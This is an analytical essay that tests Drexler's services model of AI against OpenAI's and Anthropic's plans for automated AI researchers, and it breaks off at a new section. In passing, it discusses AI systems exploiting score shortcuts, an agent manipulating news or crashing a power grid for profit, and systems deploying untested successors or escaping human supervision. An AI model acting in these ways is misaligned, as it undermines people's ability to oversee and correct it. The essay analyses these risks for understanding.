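# Frontier laboratories' plans for automated AI researchers as a test of Drexler's AI services model

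## What did the services model predict about automating AI research?

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how advanced AI might develop and what form it might take. In its model, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) or the services model, advanced AI is a growing stock of services. These include software that translates, drives, designs spacecraft or proves theorems and, most importantly, software that develops new AI services. People could then have every ability they expect from a superintelligent machine without building a single machine that has all of those abilities and pursues its own goals.

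Drexler's whole model depends on the automation of AI research. Leading laboratories, including OpenAI, have since announced that they intend to build AI systems that do this research. Their plans and results offer a way to check what Drexler expected.

Drexler's predictions take some care to check because they are scattered through the 2019 report, and the same one can be worded strongly in one place and weakly in another. He wrote the report as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, and the published version keeps that form, with forty loosely connected sections. He admits in the preface that he made only a modest effort to harmonise their terminology. The report also came out a month before OpenAI's GPT-2, an early large language model, so its examples of automated research are search programs rather than systems that read papers and write code.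 Drexler revisited the report in 2023 with language models in mind, but only the predictions he made beforehand matter for a test.

### The self-improving machine

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He also worried about whether the machine would be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed that worry at length. It centers on an agent with goals in the world, and Bostrom argued that staying in existence, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent would help such an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

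Drexler accepts Good's concept of an intelligence explosion, which he calls "quite general and plausible" in section 1.1, and he thinks the mechanisms behind it are already at work. He objects to picturing it as a machine that rebuilds itself, because AI can speed up the research that produces better AI without any system modifying itself. He thinks the literature had conflated the two ideas, and that this misled sceptics who found the self-improving agent far-fetched into concluding that fast progress was far-fetched too.

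### From tasks to automated research

Drexler's core argument, in section I.3, is that if advances in AI let people automate and speed up all human tasks bit by bit, they will also let people automate and speed up all of AI research, because the parts nobody has yet automated are human tasks. His slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), from a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, describe research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate".

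The reasoning is valid and close to trivial, so the argument depends entirely on its first premise. Drexler acknowledges this by introducing the premise with the words "by hypothesis". Anyone who thinks that AI will never manage some part of research, such as having a really new idea, can reject the premise, but his intended opponents can't, because they already expected a machine that surpasses people at everything.

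The three steps don't settle what sort of system does the work, so Drexler makes a second argument in sections 1.4 and 1.5. He argues that the tasks of AI research are only loosely connected and that none of them requires universal competence. His examples are developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, designing chips and architecture search, which means looking for good layouts for a neural network. A program can excel at one of these without being able to do the others. He remarks that a boundary drawn around a system "does not simplify its contents", so packing all the tasks into one agent would make the engineering harder. The builder would still have to supply all the same functions, and would also have to add tight integration and autonomy.

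Programs that build AI systems are themselves products of AI research. Once machines do enough of the research tasks, better research produces better programs, which in turn improve the research. Progress per unit of human effort can then rise "without obvious bound" (section 10.5), although no program in this cycle improves itself. Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement.

Drexler gives no dates. He often describes automation as approaching completeness "asymptotically", and in section II.2.1 he says he assumes nothing about how fast or in what order tasks will be automated. So what did or didn't happen by a particular year isn't evidence for or against his prediction.

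Drexler's evidence was modest. In 2017, researchers had published programs that tuned hyperparameters (the settings that people fix before training starts) and programs that found better network designs or better rules for adjusting a network during training. All three kinds of program search through a set of options, and he concedes that a person still had to define the set. He expected new sets to search, and fundamental innovations generally, to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

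The second argument has a gap: if the tasks are separable, separate systems could do them, but that doesn't make separate systems the cheapest option. A company with one model that handles most research tasks adequately might use it everywhere, even if a specialist would do better at each task, because building and maintaining forty specialists also costs money. Drexler did not expect companies to face that choice because he expected very broad systems to be hard to train, a technical judgement on which much of the model depends. In Section 17.4, he points to the trouble researchers had in transferring learning from one video game even to a similar one, and asks why anyone would expect better luck with conversation, driving and AI research in a single undifferentiated system.

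### Services and agents

In section 3.2, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver a limited result, with limited resources, in a limited time. Agents come in several kinds, and a hypothetical project can show how they differ. Suppose a laboratory wants to improve its training method so that a model reaches the same accuracy with less computation.

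A laboratory could automate AI research using services that do no planning. One program proposes changes to the training method, another does trial training runs, and another compares the results. Researchers carry the work from each program to the next and decide which changes to keep.

The laboratory could instead give the job to a *task-focused agent*, with instructions to find a change that cuts computation by a tenth, use no more than a thousand processor-hours and report by Friday. The agent plans its own experiments, writes the code, drops what fails, delivers a result and stops. This is an agent in the ordinary sense, and the services model allows for it. Section I.4 lists the development of "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the services, and section 29.3 mentions them again.

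A *general agent* would get far less direction, perhaps only the goal of improving the laboratory's models. It would keep choosing its own tasks, working on the training method one week, on the data the next, and then on buying computing time.

A *self-transforming agent* would do all of this to itself. It would apply the new training method to its own network, and the altered version would look for the next improvement, so the system doing the development would also be the one being developed. This is the main idea the 2019 report argues against.

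Drexler's usual term is "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which he uses for both general agents and self-transforming ones. In section 12.3 he describes "open-ended, self-directed, human-like capabilities", and in section 12.6 he describes a single agent that modifies itself. The distinction matters because many of his arguments are against self-transformation, and a company could build a general agent that never modifies itself.

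### Forecast, possibility and advice

Drexler calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his slides. In section 4 of the report, he argues that developers already build AI as services, that this pattern can extend to superintelligent systems, and that it is safer than the alternative, so developers should deliberately keep to it. He considers it fortunate that the description and the advice agree, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the way they already work.

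Drexler's model mixes forecasts, claims of possibility and recommendations, which makes it awkward to test because each fails in a different way. He often combines a forecast with a claim of possibility. In section 3.6 he writes that services of different kinds "will or readily could" run on distinct systems, and he repeats the phrase, sometimes with brackets, in sections 29.3, 30.4 and 32.2. The forecast is right if developers build AI the way he describes, but if they don't, he can still maintain that they could have.

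A laboratory's choices cannot refute the claim that AI research can be automated without agents, because using agents does not show that they were necessary. But its choices can refute the claim that there was little incentive to build them. The advice can fail in a different way, if people follow it and come to harm anyway, or if nobody follows it.

Six of his claims are definite enough to hold against the laboratories' record. They differ a good deal in how much they risk.

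### Claim 1: automation goes task by task, and research keeps its structure

Drexler describes AI development as a pipeline. Basic research supplies components and training methods. Developers combine these into a system for some purpose, train it on suitable data, measure its performance and revise it. He writes in section 10.3 that automation "seems unlikely to obliterate this deep and universal task structure". In his account, machines take over one step after another, but the steps stay recognisable.

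In Section 10.4, Drexler forecasts that people's work will move away from technical implementation and towards "general task description and performance evaluation". In Section 27.7, he predicts that senior decision makers will "choose to retain their authority". He reasons that a system able to make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, and that strategy rarely needs an answer in milliseconds. Missile defence does need answers that fast, so he expects people to give up tactical control but keep control of strategy.

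These are all fairly plain forecasts, but two cautions apply. Section 27 deals with markets and military strategy. Extending it to a research director who decides what a laboratory should work on next is natural, but Drexler does not do so explicitly. Section 10.4 says the model also accommodates human developers "in any role", so another twenty years of researchers writing code by hand would not contradict it.

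It would count against the services model if one system took over all of research before lesser systems had taken over the parts. It would also count against the model if the steps merged so that nobody could tell the design of an experiment from its evaluation, or if AI systems chose research directions while people still did the implementing. The strongest evidence against it would be a laboratory whose leaders let an AI system choose goals because competitors left them no time to choose for themselves. Drexler considered this competitive pressure and judged it weak.

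### Claim 2: agents are products of AI development, not its tools

Drexler makes this claim in three versions of increasing strength. The heading of section 10 calls AI agents "useful products, not necessary components". Section 1.4 says that general-purpose, self-transforming agents "play no natural role" in AI research and are possible, and possibly dangerous, products of it. The strongest version is a subordinate remark in section 28.6: "Agents are products, not development tools."

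No laboratory's decision could refute the weakest version of Drexler's claim, for the reason given above. Someone would have to show that automated research fails without general agents, for example through a long, well-funded attempt to do it with separate services that failed each time one service had to hand work to another. The remark in section 28.6 is the strongest version and, read literally, is false as soon as one laboratory routinely uses agents to develop AI.

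Drexler probably did not mean this literally. The sentence closes a point about recursive improvement, in a section on whether it is wise to give broad tasks to AGI agents, so "agents" there probably means general ones. He uses the word more loosely in section 6.3, where he accepts that any individual service provider can be modelled as an agent, and he puts service providers inside the research process. On the fairest reading, then, a task-focused agent that codes and runs experiments is not a counterexample, but a general agent at the centre of a laboratory's research that decided for itself what the other systems should do would be one, at least to section 1.4.

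### Claim 3: differentiated systems do the work

Drexler expects different services to run on "substantially distinct computational systems" (section 3.6), each with its own job and each drawing on narrower services. He expects the architecture to be "neither atomized nor monolithic". In section 28.3, he finds it hard to imagine that developers would treat all of biomedical research, or even cancer research alone, "as a single task to be learned and implemented by a generic system". In section 33.3, he applies this reasoning to AI research, arguing that the growing variety of techniques and applications counts against the idea that one general-purpose system will someday embody a world-class research process.

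Most of this is a forecast, which Drexler supports partly by arguing from what is hard to imagine, and that kind of argument is limited by the imagination of the person making it. He also gives positive reasons. In Section 17.5, he argues that a skill learned in depth, for use in many settings, is more robust than one learned within a single application. For example, a system that has learned about roads only from roads will have seen few children chasing balls, and it would have learned more about them from playgrounds. In Section 38, he adds that networks trained on a task that seems indivisible, such as translating sentences, can end up dividing the work among internal "expert" components.

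Drexler's prediction is about what a system does, not how much knowledge it has. In Section 21, he writes that a translation service may need enormous knowledge of the world, including chemistry and history, and still only translate.

The evidence would count against Drexler if one trained model wrote the code, designed the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, and specialised systems offered no advantage worth paying for. The case is harder to judge if many copies of one model work under different instructions, one as programmer and another as critic, because the copies have different roles but identical weights, the numbers fixed by training. Drexler did foresee many copies, since in section 33.4 he expects people to run any given architecture an indefinite number of times for a wide range of purposes. But he expected them to train it on diverse data for those purposes,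 and copies with identical weights fall short of "substantially distinct" systems even when their instructions differ. He could fairly claim to have predicted the division of labour in such a case, but not the lack of separate training.

### Claim 4: the developing system stays separate from what it develops

Drexler writes that AI-enabled products "are distinct from AI-enabled development systems" (section 12.6) and that "Stable systems build stable systems" (section I.6). A translation service does not need to contain the machinery for developing AI, and the system that develops it can use far more data, time and computation than the service will. Drexler therefore concludes in section 3.5 that it would be a mistake to treat self-modification as the default way systems improve.

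The reasons for separating learning from use are practical, and they are among the best in the 2019 report. Section 16 illustrates them with self-driving cars. If a thousand cars send their experience to one development centre, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience a thousand times faster than a single car could, and the training cost per car falls to a thousandth. The centre can also test new software before any car runs it. A car that learned alone and changed as it drove would have none of these advantages. Here the report's description of AI development matches its advice, since the separation is cheaper and also makes systems easier to check.

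One version of a model helping to build the next is consistent with this claim, because that is the recursive loop section 10.5 describes. The claim fails if a system in use keeps altering its own weights as it works, or if it trains its own replacement and puts it into service without a separate test. A single product that customers use for ordinary work and that its maker also uses to develop AI would be weaker evidence against section I.6. Drexler saw "little reason" to burden a translation or engineering service with the tasks of an AI developer, and such a product would combine the two kinds of work even if it never modified itself.

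Drexler leaves the boundary of self-modification somewhat vague. In section 3.5, he allows that if new code automatically replaces the old version, and people find it convenient to regard the process as internal to the system, they may naturally call it self-modification. The difference between a company that uses its model as a programming aid and one whose model runs most of the process that produces its successor is therefore a matter of degree. Where a laboratory falls between the two depends on whether the weights stay fixed after release, what tests a successor has to pass, and who decides that it has passed them, all of which an outsider can ask about.

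### Claim 5: there is little practical reason to build general agents

In section 12.1, Drexler writes, "Practical incentives for developing AGI agents appear surprisingly weak". Of the six claims, this one would be the easiest to prove wrong, because it is about people's motives, and companies reveal their motives by how they spend money.

Drexler's argument answers two reasons that people had given for thinking AGI agents unavoidable. The first was that self-improving AI would produce them almost automatically. He replies that separate services can automate the research. The second was that AGI agents would have a unique value that nobody could resist. He argues in section 12.3 that people value an AI system for what it does, whether it drives a car, cares for a patient or disarms an opponent, so what matters is the scope, quality, reliability and price of the service. Military rivalry,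 economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare "do not in themselves call for such agents". If a general capacity to develop services can supply any service on demand, an agent adds nothing that anybody would pay for.

Drexler writes in section 11.4 that self-improving AGI systems would be a compelling option "only if there were no comparable or superior alternatives". He assumes that services will provide such an alternative because they will come first and be easier to build. The argument does not apply if a broad system comes first or costs less than the set of services meant to make it unnecessary. His economic argument therefore depends on his technical judgement about how difficult broad systems are to train.

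To refute the claim, one would look for laboratories that invested large sums in general agents for commercial or competitive reasons. Heavy investment in task-focused agents would not refute it, because Drexler counts those among the services. Investment in agents that work across many kinds of task with little direction would be evidence against section 12.1. Investment in agents that rebuild themselves would also be evidence against section II.5.1, where he calls the incentives for that kind "remarkably small".

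### Claim 6: a bounded task keeps a system on that task

Optimisation, in machine learning, means adjusting a system step by step until it scores as well as it can on some measure. Drexler argues that optimising an AI system for one task limits its capacity for others, just as engineers who design a race car for speed leave no room for a busload of passengers. In section 9.4, he expects pressure to reduce model size, training time and running cost to exclude investment in off-task abilities and activities. He writes in section 11.6 that the optimised parts of an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Much of the literature on AI risk instead treats optimisation as a source of danger, because a stronger optimiser finds stranger ways to reach its objective.

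This forecast about what training does depends on conditions given in Section 8.4. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and the measure must penalize the system for using resources and for unintended effects on people. Section 8.1 calls these "natural conditions for AI services", which is a further forecast about how developers will set up their training.

The second half of the claim is about where research takes place. Section 24.3 separates basic AI research, which produces algorithms and training methods, from applications, which act in the world. The research loops don't need a direct link to applications, so they "need not have direct effects on the world". In Drexler's account, people can set the goals of the research and oversee it from outside the loop without slowing it down. He says that laboratories can keep fast research sealed off, but he does not predict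 that they will.

An obvious objection to the first half is that training rewards a score, which may be a poor stand-in for the task. A system that finds a shortcut to a high score wastes nothing by that measure, however far the shortcut is from what its developers wanted. Drexler acknowledges in Section 8.5 that badly defined goals can lead to perverse plans, but replies that planning itself uses computation, so pressure to economize leaves little room for it. This reply works for elaborate schemes that bring no reward, but not for shortcuts that take little computation and raise the score. His claim in Section 9.4 allows for such shortcuts, since it rules out only hidden activity that is both resource-intensive and irrelevant to the external objective.

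Systems that were given a bounded research task and went outside it would be evidence against the forecast, and stronger evidence if they did so more with further training. If the developers had not penalised the systems for using resources and causing side effects, however, the conditions of section 8.4 did not hold, and the evidence would count against the assumption that developers naturally meet them. Only a demonstration that automated research cannot make progress without internet access would count against the possibility of a sealed laboratory. A company that connects its research systems to the internet has given up the protection Drexler described, but has not shown that a sealed laboratory is unworkable.

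### General agents will probably come anyway

In section 12.10 of his 2019 report, Drexler writes that "it seems likely that AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". He expects services to make general agents easier to build, because a set of services that can develop any AI system can develop those too. In section 14.8 he raises the possibility, "or likelihood", that people will set adaptive agents to pursue open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible. Section 18.9 describes one such agent with internet access, which could raise the value of its investments by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

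Drexler also warns, in sections 11.7 and 14.8, that stable components, once coupled, could behave in unexpected and agent-like ways that nobody intended. He thinks developers will find this problem easier to handle than a self-modifying adversary, and he asks for further study of it.

Section 12.10 also contains the admission that matters most for a test: "There is no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". Without such a line, a critic and a defender of the model could each cite the same system as evidence. The definitions make this worse. In section 13.3, Drexler equates the "comprehensive" in CAIS with the "general" in AGI, so the model is meant to cover every possible service. He adds that fully developed services would include a seamless interface that behaves as people had imagined a well-aligned AGI agent would. A single assistant that seems to do everything might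 therefore be a set of services behind an interface, as Drexler described. To tell the difference, one has to check who assigns the system its tasks, whether those tasks end, and whether the system changes itself while doing them.

Drexler expected general agents sooner or later, so their existence alone is a weak test of his model. The order of arrival is a better test, because in section 29.3 he predicts that broad services of superintelligent quality will arrive, or could readily arrive, before agents of the same quality. The motive for building agents is also a better test. Drexler thought that people would build AGI out of scientific curiosity and a long-standing wish to realise a dream. General agents built for those reasons would fit his prediction, but if laboratories build them because customers pay for them, or because they speed up the laboratories' own research, he was wrong about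 the incentives.

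## Do the laboratories' announced plans contradict the model?

OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and says it now has one. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both goals bear most directly on claim 2, that agents are products of AI development and not its tools, because a laboratory that builds an agent to do its research seems to be using it as a tool. How serious a problem this is for Drexler's model depends on how much the agent decides for itself, which OpenAI's documents and the press reports about them describe differently.

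### What OpenAI has said it will build

OpenAI first announced a goal of this kind in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, a system that would work on making AI act as people intend. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

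OpenAI's current goals, presented in a livestream in October 2025, cover AI research in general. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the intern would significantly speed up human research and the 2028 system would be a fully autonomous researcher, able to run independent projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman's phrase "legitimate AI researcher" and takes it to mean an AI that can handle an entire research project by itself. Apart from Altman's phrase, all of this is journalists' paraphrase, so "fully autonomous" may overstate what OpenAI meant.

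Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 the automated researcher had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. The intern would do tasks that take a person a few days, and the 2028 system would consist of many agents. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that could keep working indefinitely.

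OpenAI's own account in June was more restrained. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, list the automated researcher first among the company's three main goals and want it to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". They believe that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with its staff. This target is a share of the work, whereas the target in the 2025 reports was for what a system can do alone, so a laboratory could reach it with a very large number of intern-level AI systems. Altman and Pachocki also reject automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and they give people the long-term job of deciding what is worth doing.

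OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has reached this goal. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that often fails or needs help could still satisfy it. But the standard of a few days' work had appeared in Heaven's article six months earlier, so OpenAI did not invent it after seeing the results.

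In the same post, OpenAI describes the automated AI researcher more loosely, saying it "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements". OpenAI doesn't specify a task length or a test for success. It says that, as of September 2026, people "still" set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It doesn't promise that this will still be true in 2028.

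OpenAI attaches conditions to the plan. It says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, its term for AI speeding up the development of later AI. It also says that whether to continue must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It has acted on that promise at least once, when it paused some training that summer after a security incident. But OpenAI names no measurement that would force it to stop, and it decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

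In its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI adds that readers should not take its reporting as "an intention to pursue full RSI". In September, it had called progress toward aligned RSI important for its mission, while doubting that rapid RSI was necessarily something to pursue. The two statements are compatible if "full" means that people are no longer involved in the process, but OpenAI does not define the word. The November wording makes the company's ambition sound smaller, but it does not withdraw either goal.

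The table sets the intern beside the two descriptions of the researcher.

| | Intern | Researcher, as The Decoder and Harvey reported it in 2025 | Researcher, in OpenAI's posts of June and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of task | Well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Entire research projects | No length given; AI does "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research |
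| Who chooses the question | People | Unclear, though "independent" projects suggest the system | People decide what is worth doing; nothing on individual research questions |
| Supervision | Human direction | Full autonomy | Human supervision |
| Date | September 2026, which OpenAI says it met | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Safety conditions | OpenAI will slow or stop if it cannot safeguard its systems | OpenAI outlined a safety architecture along with the goals | OpenAI will slow or stop if it cannot safeguard its systems |

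### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's disclosures are about the pace of AI research. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors, before its planned public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who thinks Anthropic has already met that definition.

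Outsiders can learn little about claim 2 from a threshold of this sort, because Anthropic could cross it with either one general agent running the laboratory or a thousand narrow programs that each save a researcher ten minutes. Crossing it would be good evidence for Drexler's broader expectation, shared by nearly everyone in this debate, that automated research would speed up progress in AI. The threshold also doesn't specify any system that Anthropic means to build or a date for building one.

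Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares Google's published figures on how its staff use AI with well-known forecasts. Figures on use are not a plan either. The test of claim 2 therefore rests on OpenAI's goals, which don't show what Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta intend. If a laboratory had promised to hand its research agenda to an AI system, that would be harder to reconcile with Drexler's model than anything OpenAI has written.

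### The intern is a service

A service, in Drexler's sense, has a client and usually has limits on scope, time and resources. Suppose a researcher at OpenAI asks the intern to find out by Thursday why a training run keeps becoming unstable. The researcher is the client, the scope is the instability of that one run, and the deadline limits the time. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention resources, so somebody at the laboratory would have to set a computing budget, which the definition doesn't rule out.

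The trade press describes the arrangement in much the same way. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as several agents working in parallel, each on a bounded piece of work, while human researchers decide what needs doing. Apart from the word "agents", this closely resembles Drexler's forecast for human researchers in section 10.4.

One might object that this argument depends entirely on the term "well-defined". A task that lasts several days contains many smaller decisions, and the person who assigns it can't specify them all. To explain the unstable training run, the intern has to decide which causes to suspect, which experiments would distinguish between them, and when the evidence is good enough to stop. As tasks get longer, the person specifies a smaller share of what the system does.

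OpenAI's planned research intern would make some decisions that nobody made beforehand, but that doesn't make it a general agent. Drexler's model includes agents that plan, and planning involves making such decisions. The intern fits the model because somebody else chooses the problem and the job ends. If OpenAI's researchers gave it assignments such as "make training better", with no deadline or measure of success, it would no longer fit its own definition or be a clear example of a service.

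*Iron Makes Iron* asks a similar question about Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and *Iron Makes Iron* asks who specifies those tasks. Its author, who works for one of Anthropic's competitors, suspects that human researchers very often do, following objectives that managers and executives have set for the whole company. The question is still the right one to ask of any laboratory, since a finding about well-specified tasks leaves out the work of specifying them.

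### From direction to supervision

OpenAI says that the intern works under human "direction" and that the researcher will work under human "supervision". It doesn't comment on the change of word, which may be an accident of drafting. In ordinary use, though, supervision leaves more to the worker than direction does. A technician working under direction is told which samples to run, while a doctoral student working under supervision is eventually expected to come up with the research question.

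Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes something closer to the doctoral student. Writing in Fortune two days after OpenAI's September post, he writes that the automated researcher could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. He gives no source for this, and OpenAI's post contains no such sentence. His description fits the 2025 reports of independent projects but seems to conflict with what Altman and Pachocki wrote in June about people deciding what is worth doing.

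The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because broad research questions contain narrower ones. A director may decide that cheaper training is worth pursuing. Somebody then has to ask whether the savings should come from the data, the network or the chips and, more narrowly, whether showing the model its training examples in a different order would help. If the director makes the first choice and the system makes the rest, Altman and Pachocki are right that people decide what is worth doing, and Kahn is right that the system sets its own research questions.

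Whether the plans contradict claim 2 depends on the point at which the system starts making its own choices. In the mildest case, a person gives the automated researcher a question, such as whether the order of training examples matters, and the system spends two months answering it. It would then be a more capable version of the intern. Its project would be longer than any the intern gets, but would still have a client, a subject and an end.

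The automated researcher might instead propose twenty questions and let a person choose among them. This also fits the model. Drexler's list of tasks for an AI development service, in section I.4, includes suggesting implementations and requesting clarifications, which is consistent with his forecast that people will keep strategic authority. In practice, however, a director might approve nineteen of every twenty proposals without reading them, and would then no longer be making the choice. To tell whether this was happening, an outside observer would need to know how often people rejected proposals.

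The last possibility is that OpenAI tells the system to advance deep learning without giving it a bounded task. The system picks a question, works on it until it finishes or gives up, and then picks another, while people watch and can step in. This would fit Pachocki's picture, in Heaven's account, of systems that work indefinitely. Such a system would be a general agent in the relevant sense, and it would be at the centre of the laboratory's research, where Drexler said such agents have no natural role.

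A defender of the model could reply that a laboratory that ran for months with people only monitoring it would not by itself contradict Drexler. In section II.2.3 he allows that basic AI research could be "open-ended, recursive, and fast, yet non-problematic", and in section II.5.3 he thinks it could be safe with relatively little human guidance. In section 24, he allows people to oversee research from outside the loop and distinguishes guiding the research from merely monitoring it. He also describes the general capacity to develop services as a pool of functions that many services provide together, and says that this capacity is "not itself a thing or an agent". OpenAI's planned system of many agents could turn out to be such a pool.

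The reply works only if no single agent sets the agenda. "Multi-agent" can describe a data center where a thousand task-focused agents do the experiments, and people or some fixed procedure decide what the experiments are for. That data center is a pool of services with an unusually large output. The term can also describe a data center where one agent continually decides what the other thousand will do. In that case, the deciding agent is a general agent and the thousand are its services.

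Asking whether the system has a client does not help either. In section 3.2, Drexler suggests that an autonomous system that serves nobody's purposes is better described in terms of its own goals than as a service. But OpenAI would always be the client of an automated researcher that it built and ran. By that criterion alone, no system that a company builds for its own benefit and keeps under control could count against the model, so the test has to depend on the limits on scope and time.

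If supervision means monitoring, its value depends on how well people can see what the system is doing. Kahn reports that Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind," on the same day as the September post. In it he warned that reading a model's written reasoning, one of the main ways to check on it, is becoming less reliable as models improve. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend more and more on confidence in monitoring, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. He also wants people to remain involved in improving AI. Since Pachocki presented the plan, his views are some evidence that OpenAI doesn't want a researcher that nobody directs. They are also a reason to doubt that "under human supervision" would much limit a system that chose its own questions.

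### How much a plan can show

A company's plan to build a system is good evidence that it wants the system but poor evidence that it will succeed. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had a team that planned to build an automated alignment researcher within four years, but less than a year later the team no longer existed. Treating that announcement as a test of Drexler's model would have meant testing the model against a system that the team never delivered.

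Wording is also easy to change. Between October 2025 and September 2026, descriptions of the 2028 system went from full autonomy to human supervision, while the date stayed the same. Part of the difference arises because journalists wrote some of the descriptions and the company wrote others. Part may be due to the occasion, since a livestream about the company's future encourages bolder language than a post about risk. OpenAI also hedged in June by writing that AI "may" do a significant fraction of its research. In March 2028 it could announce success with a system that does a great deal of research without choosing any of it.

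The plan for a researcher that sets its own questions also depends on an ability that OpenAI's staff don't yet credit to their agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that specialists at OpenAI said the key ideas behind the company's latest models had still come mostly from people. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage, said they had worked out some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought they were better than the agents at picking promising directions, though one pre-training specialist was not at all sure this would last.

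These staff are judging their own value, which people tend to rate highly, but they also know the most about the agents. The exceptions come from the part of the laboratory where new methods matter most. They suggest that a system that chooses its own questions well would be a new achievement, and that more of what the intern already does might not be enough. Nobody knows whether sixteen months is long enough for that. Naam argues that the length of the tasks AI can handle in OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied, which is a reason for caution about the date.

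A plan is stronger evidence when the claim being tested is about motives. Drexler's claim 5 is that companies have little practical reason to build general agents. If a company announces and funds one, that is evidence against the claim even if the project fails. Claim 2 is mostly about how AI research works, so a system in use counts for much more than an intention. The intern is in use. One can doubt that it meets OpenAI's definition, since OpenAI wrote the definition and did the measuring, but claim 2 doesn't depend on how good the agents are. It is enough that researchers routinely develop AI with them.

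### Agents as tools and as products

The remark in section 28.6 that agents are "products, not development tools" is false if read literally. OpenAI planned and built an agent for developing AI, and its researchers now use it throughout the day. The goal for 2028 would extend this practice.

The contrast between products and tools was never very sound, even within Drexler's report. In section 10.5 he counts AI systems that do exploratory research as products of research and development. Something can be both a product and a tool, as a lathe is a product of the machine-tool industry, which uses lathes to make more lathes. OpenAI's agents are also products in the commercial sense, since customers can pay for coding agents like the ones its researchers use.

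Drexler himself seems to have moved away from the contrast. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), his retrospective on the report, summarises the model as one in which "task-focused agents are among the components" of flexible systems of services. The 2019 abstract had called agents "a class of service-providing products" rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress. He doesn't present the later wording as a correction, and it fits the passages in the 2019 report that include task-oriented agents among the services. The 2023 wording came too late to count as a prediction, but it supports the charitable reading of section 28.6, under which the intern is not a counterexample.

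The claim in section 1.4 that general-purpose, self-transforming agents play no natural role in AI research rules out more, and it is still open. The intern wouldn't contradict it, nor would a 2028 researcher that worked on questions people gave it or chose its questions from a list people reviewed. A researcher that set its own agenda would contradict the part about general-purpose agents, but it would contradict the part about self-transformation only if it also rebuilt itself.

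*Iron Makes Iron* distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as iron tools were in making more and better iron. It is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. *Iron Makes Iron* finds ample evidence of weak recursion at OpenAI and Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. Drexler expected something close to weak recursion, which he called recursive technology improvement. Strong recursion is not quite the self-transforming agent he argued against, because a system could design and train a separate successor without changing its own weights. But it would put a general agent in charge of AI development, which would refute section 1.4. OpenAI has said that it does not know how to reach full RSI safely, and that reporting on its progress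 does not mean it intends to reach it.

Section 10 opens with the most modest claim, that agents are "useful products, not necessary components". OpenAI's plans do not contradict this, since neither its June post nor its September post compares agents with a set of separate services. The company may have chosen agents because nothing else worked, because they were cheaper, or because it already had them.

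Drexler's model gets little support from the survival of a claim so hard to refute, but it gets more from the plan to automate AI research. In section I.9 he suggested shifting research effort toward AI that helps to develop AI, and treating progress in that automation as a leading indicator of how fast the technology would move. OpenAI has made developing such AI a main company goal, and has asked governments to require laboratories to track and publish their progress in automating research.

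## Which research tasks do AI agents now do inside the laboratories?

Claim 1 is Drexler's forecast that machines will take over AI research one step at a time, while people move towards describing tasks and judging results and keep authority over strategy. Announced goals are weak evidence about this claim, because it concerns how people and machines divide the daily work. OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on that division during 2026, but the figures are rough, and several don't measure what their headlines suggest.

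### A list of research tasks

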